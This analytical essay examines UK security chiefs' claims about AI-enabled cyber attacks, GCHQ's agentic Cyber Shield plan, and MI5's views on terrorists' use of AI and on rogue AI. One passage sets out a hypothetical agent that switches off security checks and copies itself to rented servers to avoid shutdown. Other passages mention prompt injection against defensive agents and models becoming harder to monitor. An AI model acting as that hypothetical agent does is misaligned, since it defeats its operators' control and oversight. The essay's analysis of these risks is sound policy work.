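The figure comes from the 2025 review. Parliament's research office, POST, noted that 204 of the 429 incidents in that review were nationally significant. Cueto (2025), in *UK faces four major cyberattacks weekly*, added that 18 of them were in a higher category, "highly significant". But the 2026 review included only 80 nationally significant incidents.

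That is hard to reconcile with Horne's April speech. The review year was then about 33 weeks old, so four incidents a week would already have produced about 130. The NCSC has probably changed how it classifies or counts incidents. The earlier rise is also hard to interpret, because between 2024 and 2025 the total barely changed while the share that the NCSC rated nationally significant rose from 21% to 48%. Attacks may have become much more serious in a single year, or the NCSC may have begun to use the label more readily.

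According to RUSI, Horne said in his June lecture that in the year to May 2026 the NCSC had dealt with over 200 incidents that hit critical infrastructure or the organisations supporting it. The agency believed states were behind about 75% of them. The headline of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives a shorter period. Twelve months is more plausible, because 200 in five months would be 40 a month, and the NCSC handled only about 28 incidents of all kinds a month in its 2026 review year.

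The 75% figure is based on secret intelligence that outsiders can't check. It also covers only the cases that reached the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ and so may be more likely to notice a Russian spy than an ordinary criminal. Still, there is public evidence that states target infrastructure. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service, the FSB, for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people.

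These figures cover the number and severity of incidents and who was responsible, but not how much AI contributed. An investigator who finds that an intruder used a stolen password usually can't tell whether a person or an AI agent entered it. Figures on how quickly attackers exploit the flaws that new patches fix, or how many victims one group can attack at once, would be more useful.

AI companies sometimes have better evidence, because they can see how hackers use their models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations, and had breached a few of them. The report is good evidence that AI contributes to real attacks, but it doesn't show what share of Britain's incidents involve AI.

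### Basic security or AI?

The sceptical view is that talk of AI distracts organisations from dull security work they should have done years ago. The NCSC's own review offers a lot of support for this. In 88% of incidents at large organisations, the attacker got in by one of four old methods: a public-facing application, phishing, a valid account or a remote-access service. Prompt patching, passkeys and closing unused remote access would stop many such attacks, whether or not they involved AI.

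The 88% figure doesn't show that AI is unimportant, though, because it covers only how attackers got in. An attacker who uses AI to write an exploit for a public website falls into the same category as one who writes it by hand.

Horne largely agrees with the sceptics about what to do. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes a speech in which he said incidents would rise because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale, not because AI had created new kinds of attack. AI therefore makes basic security more valuable. A council with an unpatched server used to have a fair chance that no competent hacker would bother with it. If attackers can search every council in the country with almost no effort, it loses that protection.

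This is a good answer, but the basics won't stop every attack. The NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) recommends them as the best way to repel "many of the commodity attacks" the NCSC sees, which use widely available tools. Quick patching can't stop a state that uses AI to find a flaw nobody else knows about. Organisations then need other measures, such as dividing their networks so that one break-in doesn't expose everything.

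Getting organisations to act is also a problem. Horne said in December 2024 that far more of them needed to follow the NCSC's advice, and 18 months later he was still seeing "far too many" significant incidents because the fundamentals weren't in place. Jarnecki, a RUSI researcher, said of the 2025 review that the NCSC was doing what it could within a limited mandate, but he doubted that national strategy was moving fast enough.

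The government has mostly relied on encouragement. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) announced £90 million for cyber resilience, including help for smaller businesses, and a voluntary pledge for large organisations to make cyber security a board responsibility. A bill to strengthen the rules on essential services was still going through the House of Commons in May 2026.

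### The blueprint for a national defence

Keast-Butler's most ambitious proposal, which took up one sentence of her Bletchley Park lecture, was a national cyber defence that would use agentic AI at machine speed. She said GCHQ had developed a blueprint for it. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that she gave few details. The system was probably several years from completion, according to *UK cyberspying chief calls AI 'an unstoppable force' and warns about Russia*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 920 The Answer.

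GCHQ has not published the blueprint, but the NCSC released an outline on 7 July under the name Cyber Shield. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks. Each organisation would control the agents working inside it, and the agents would exchange warnings securely. The NCSC also wants to scan critical British internet addresses automatically for exposed flaws, and to block known malicious websites and networks across the country. It plans to start with government and critical infrastructure, and admits to "significant delivery challenges".

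An invented case shows roughly how this might work. A red agent at a water company finds a forgotten login page that lets outsiders into a server, and engineers close the page. A week later, a blue agent at a hospital detects someone trying to get in the same way. It cuts the connection and sends other organisations a description of the attack, and within minutes agents at other hospitals and power companies block the attacker. Without the system, those organisations might learn of the attack days later from an emailed alert.

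Mistakes could spread just as fast. If an attacker makes a payroll company's normal traffic look hostile, the agents may cut the company off everywhere at once. The agents would also read text written by attackers, which exposes them to prompt injection. Requiring a person to approve every block would reduce these dangers but remove most of the speed. GCHQ accepted in 2021 that cyber defence must often act without waiting for a person, but blocking one connection is a much smaller decision than disconnecting a supplier nationwide. The July outline does not specify which actions an agent may take by itself or who pays for the damage when it gets one wrong.

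Stan (2026) reported the funding in October in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, and the NCSC explained what the money was for in its review that autumn.

- Cyber Shield's first phase gets £60 million and will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC will supply the platform and intelligence about threats, while security companies and open-source developers build the agents.
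- A new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV) gets £70 million to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy with AI.

The NCSC cites research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, so the £130 million would pay for itself if it prevented 1% of one year's losses.

The best evidence that the approach can work comes from Project DROMOS, in which the government used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. It began as a four-week pilot and expanded to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. The number of real issues and the number the government has fixed matter more than the number found. DROMOS and NERV both speed up the search for flaws, but somebody still has to repair them. Galbraith (2026) likewise argued in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity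 push faces a readiness problem* that success depends on execution as well as technology.

Britain will also need AI models for this work, and the leading frontier AI companies are American. The NCSC has said that Cyber Shield can only work with the help of such companies. A minister defended the October funding by saying that the country shouldn't rely entirely on technology built overseas. Keast-Butler had taken a more relaxed view in May, saying that sovereignty needn't mean "made in the UK" if the country manages its suppliers and data carefully.

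### Does AI favour attack or defence?

In its 2024 review, the NCSC expected AI to help defenders more than their adversaries. In 2026 it still held that the "structural advantage" would remain with defenders, because they own their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. But it added that this advantage "is not a given" and would take investment and discipline. A joint post by the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC, described in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, listed three uses of AI for defenders: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response.

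The NCSC's reasoning is strongest for software makers. They have the full source code, can run the best models on it before release, and need to fix each flaw only once. If they keep finding and fixing flaws this way, attackers should eventually find fewer worth exploiting.

Attackers also have advantages, because they need only one way in and lose little when they fail. A criminal who can run an AI agent a thousand times will find it very useful even if it succeeds in only three attempts out of ten. An agent that unreliable is useless for defence, because its mistakes shut down legitimate work. Defenders therefore have to test their agents much more carefully, which takes time. SecurityWeek claimed that bad actors always adopt new technology faster than defenders. That is too strong as a general rule, but the extra testing is a good reason to expect it with AI agents.

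The answer probably differs between organisations, much as the NCSC predicted in 2025. A cloud company that can update all its servers within hours will probably become harder to attack, while a hospital or water company with 15-year-old equipment that it can't readily change will probably become easier to attack, at least for the next few years. So Horne's concern about critical infrastructure is well founded, although his incident figures provide little evidence about AI.

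## Terrorists, hostile states and autonomous AI: Ken McCallum at MI5

Keast-Butler and Horne talk mostly about attacks on computers. MI5 deals with people who plan bombings, assassinations and sabotage, so Ken McCallum first asked how AI might help such people. Since October 2025 he has also asked whether an AI system could become a threat without any terrorist or foreign government behind it.

### Before 2025

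In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021), McCallum discussed end-to-end encryption at more length than any other technology. This encryption stops anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), he mentioned a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, but did not list AI among the threats. In October 2023 he met the heads of the other Five Eyes domestic security agencies in California, where their main worry was that China would steal Western research, including AI research.

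### The October 2025 speech

McCallum discussed AI separately in his October 2025 update, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025) reprints the speech in full. He first described how would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets, while states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks. MI5 also used AI, which could find the one photograph with a gun in it in a large collection, or a phrase in suspects' messages that revealed an assassination plot.

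He then discussed possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the danger of hype. He described himself as broadly a technology optimist and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". Insurance Journal (2025) contrasted this with technology leaders' warnings of a future like the *Terminator* films, in which a machine becomes self-aware and tries to wipe out humanity.

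McCallum said AI might never "mean" people harm, but it would be "reckless" to ignore its potential to cause harm. An AI system could cause harm without being conscious or hating anyone. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep a payment service running and judges it only on how rarely the service stops. Security checks sometimes interrupt the service, so the agent switches them off. It also copies itself to rented servers in case someone shuts down the original. The company has now lost control of the agent. AI researchers call the underlying problem alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people actually want, including in situations its designers didn't foresee.

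McCallum didn't explain why ignoring the risk would be reckless, but the likely reason is the time it takes to prepare. In the first week of a crisis, MI5 couldn't hire specialists, learn how AI companies keep their records and agree with other agencies who does what. The effort of some early planning is small compared with the possible damage. But the same reasoning would justify planning for almost any imaginable disaster, so it needs some evidence that AI systems really do get round their overseers, and he gave none in 2025.

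An AI system would also be an unusual subject for MI5. Its officers normally look for people who have both the intention and the ability to do harm, and they find them by recruiting informants, following suspects and reading messages. These methods don't work well on software that has no accomplices and perhaps no intentions. The Security Service Act 1989 leaves room for such work, though, because it gives MI5 the job of protecting national security "in particular", but not only, against spies, terrorists and saboteurs.

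The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* reported that British spies had begun work on rogue AI, but McCallum described only "thinking deeply" about it with GCHQ and the AI Security Institute. He announced something more definite a year later.

### The October 2026 speech

In 2025 McCallum said that terrorists were trying to use AI. By 13 October 2026 he was more specific, saying that MI5 had caught some of them seeking to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack with it. AI-enabled drones added "a new twist", according to Ana Maria Constantin (2026) in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*. The twist is probably that a drone able to steer itself or recognise a target doesn't need a constant radio link to a pilot. Jamming that link is one of the main ways to stop an ordinary drone.

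McCallum's greatest concern about AI misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He said this had not happened. Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report, adds that he feared a "capability uplift" for fairly unsophisticated attackers if governments failed to put effective guardrails around AI.

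McCallum then described AI as a risk in itself. He said human history offers "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". In 2025 he had worried about systems that escape human control, and this remark was about systems that might also outwit the people trying to regain control.

### Terrorists' use of AI

MI5 gave no figures or details about the terrorists it had caught, so outsiders can't tell whether AI made any of them more dangerous. Someone who asks a chatbot about a building's entrances, for example, may learn nothing they couldn't find on a map.

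Some public cases support parts of his account, most clearly on propaganda. After gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow in 2024, supporters of the so-called Islamic State made a video in which an AI-generated newsreader in a helmet and combat fatigues presented the group's news. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, cites the video in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) as a sign of how little such groups now need to produce propaganda. An example for planning is the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Police there said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, though as a serving special forces soldier he may not have needed much help.

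McCallum's lists of AI uses leave out chatbots encouraging an attacker, which has happened in Britain. On Christmas Day 2021 a 19-year-old broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion, which had encouraged him when he described his plan. He was isolated and mentally ill, and the chatbot gave him approval that once would have had to come from another extremist, though it taught him nothing about weapons or targets.

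### How close are AI-enabled bioweapons?

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, thinks states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern. AI "amplifies expertise that is already there", she told the Guardian in remarks Constantin quotes. Besides information, an attacker needs practical know-how, materials, equipment and a means of delivery, which remain large barriers.

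This is a real disagreement with McCallum, who stressed unsophisticated attackers. Some invented numbers show how AI's effect depends on what the attacker already has. Suppose an attack needs five things: information, hands-on skill, materials, equipment and delivery. An amateur with an independent 30% chance of managing each has about a 0.2% chance of managing all five. If AI raises the chance for information to 90%, the total rises to 0.7%. For a well-equipped laboratory that lacks only information, with a 90% chance for each of the other four, the same help raises the total from about 20% to 59%. AI triples the chance in both cases, but that adds about 39 percentage points for the laboratory and only 0.5 for the amateur.

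If AI can also teach hands-on skill, so that skill and information are both at 90%, the amateur's overall chance of success rises to 2.2%, or one in 46. That is nine times the original figure. It would be alarming if many people tried, since a single success with a contagious disease could kill a great many people. So the risk depends a good deal on whether AI can coach people through laboratory work or only give them facts.

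Results from the AI Security Institute are mixed. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the institute found models had improved at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells, and many laboratories design them routinely. But the institute had reported in December 2025 that models could give better advice than experts with doctorates on why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong. Troubleshooting is part of the practical know-how that Lentzos counts as a barrier, so that barrier may be getting lower, though AI doesn't supply the materials or equipment.

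Scientists have recently used specialised biological AI to produce novel viruses. Steph Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, sees this as a reason to build several layers of defence while there is still time. Those scientists had laboratories and training, so their work fits Lentzos's picture better than McCallum's. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article whose title means roughly "The day AI gives birth to bioweapons", describes an experiment in which drug-discovery software, run in reverse, proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These were computer designs for chemicals, and somebody would still have had to make them. The article also notes that quite a few scientists consider the present safeguards sufficient.

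There is also some evidence that people are trying. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that in five cases users had hidden their country while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins (Kaelber, 2026, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*). Hiding a location is suspicious but doesn't prove a plan to kill anyone, since a legitimate researcher might do it in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

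McCallum was therefore right to describe AI-enabled bioweapons as a possibility rather than something terrorists can already make. His emphasis on unsophisticated attackers is harder to support today, though it could become right if AI keeps getting better at practical coaching. His call for guardrails makes sense either way. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* in 2024 that governments should make developers test advanced biological models for dangerous abilities and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening would hinder amateurs regardless of what a chatbot had told them, but it would do less to stop a state that can make its own DNA.

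### Can AI systems evade control?

The evidence for McCallum's warning about autonomous AI became much stronger between his two speeches. OpenAI paused some of its AI training twice in 2026, the second time after a research model had gained limited internet access. On the day of McCallum's 2026 speech, OpenAI told MPs that more incidents of rogue AI might come to light, Constantin reported. In December the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which overseers had relied on to see what a model was doing.

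These are small-scale examples of what McCallum described in 2025 as a potential future risk. OpenAI noticed the problem, stopped the work and later resumed it. Nobody has shown that a system escaped and kept running outside its developer's control, let alone that it endangered the country. When researchers tell a model to escape from a simulated environment, they learn whether it can, but not whether it would try without being told. The reassuring evidence is also incomplete, because a company can only report the incidents it detects, and it will detect fewer if models become harder to monitor.

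McCallum's remark about a smarter actor is harder to test. He was talking about something that might out-think people in general. Soviet agents have outwitted MI5, including Anthony Blunt, who worked inside it, and Kim Philby at MI6, but they were human, and investigators could make sense of their loyalties, fears and mistakes.

Sceptics can fairly reply that intelligence isn't the same as power, because people control the computers, electricity and access to other systems that an AI system needs. This is reassuring as long as people keep such systems confined, but companies are connecting AI agents to email, bank accounts and other companies' software. A clever system could also persuade or deceive someone who has the access it lacks.

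Because there is no precedent, nobody can estimate the risk from past cases, the way insurers estimate the risk of house fires. This doesn't show that disaster is likely, and people who are sure of catastrophe are claiming to know more than they can, as are people who dismiss the risk.

### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

In the same 2026 speech, McCallum announced a practical response, the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC). It belongs to MI5 but draws on experts from the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. Its task is to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give government departments "a single version of the truth" about the danger.

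AITAC is MI5's third centre of this kind, after those for terrorism and state threats. The oldest, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), dates from 2003. It brings together staff from many departments and agencies, and sets the national threat level for terrorism independently of ministers. Its analysts assess threats but leave investigations and policy to others. If AITAC works the same way, it might tell ministers how likely a new model is to help a terrorist, but it wouldn't decide whether the developer may release it.

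The model has a good record of getting agencies to share what they know. But a single assessment can still be wrong, and then everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake. In May 2005 JTAC lowered the threat level, and six weeks later suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later found that the decision had not been unreasonable on the intelligence available. Experts disagree more deeply about AI, as Lentzos and McCallum do about who benefits most from it. Ministers would learn more from an assessment that explained such disagreements than from one that averaged them out.

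AITAC will also depend on companies for information. Much of what MI5 knows about terrorists comes from its own secret sources, but the best evidence about AI is often in the test results and misuse records of companies, mostly American ones. It is unclear whether AITAC can require companies to hand this evidence over or will have to ask, whether it will set a public threat level as JTAC does, and how much of its work it will publish. If it publishes very little, outsiders won't be able to judge how well it separates bluster from reality.

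### Recommendation algorithms and nearer threats

Pandith called AITAC a sensible initiative, but thought McCallum had understated the threat from a much older kind of AI, the machine-learning algorithms that social media companies use to recommend posts to each person. She argued that these algorithms create echo chambers that radicalise young people. McCallum had mentioned "polarizing algorithms" only in passing.

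Young people are a large part of MI5's work. In 2024 he said that 13% of the people MI5 was investigating for terrorism were under 18 (techUK, *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update*, 2024), and in 2025 he said that children under 17 accounted for one in five of the previous year's 232 terrorism arrests. How far algorithms are to blame is less certain. Annie Chen and colleagues, who tracked what American adults watched on YouTube in 2020, found that most viewers of extremist channels already held strong resentments and often subscribed to such channels, and that recommendations rarely led other people to them. But they didn't study teenagers, and other platforms rely more heavily on recommendations than YouTube did then. MI5 can't tell social media companies how to design their services, which is a matter for Parliament and the regulator, Ofcom. But a public warning from MI5's head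 would probably influence both.

Dominic Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, objected that the speech read like a spy film script and that MI5 was not ready for more immediate dangers. MI5 faces many such dangers. McCallum himself said that its caseload of state threats had quadrupled in a decade, and that more than 50 people had been arrested over plots linked to Iran. In 2021 he had also explained the trade-off in taking on a new priority, saying that every decision to investigate one thing is in effect a decision not to investigate another.

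The strength of this objection depends on what AITAC takes from other work. Assigning a few dozen analysts to it would not leave MI5 short of surveillance teams, and some of them will study things that terrorists and hostile states are already doing. But few people understand both frontier AI and intelligence work, and the NCSC and the AI Security Institute need them too.
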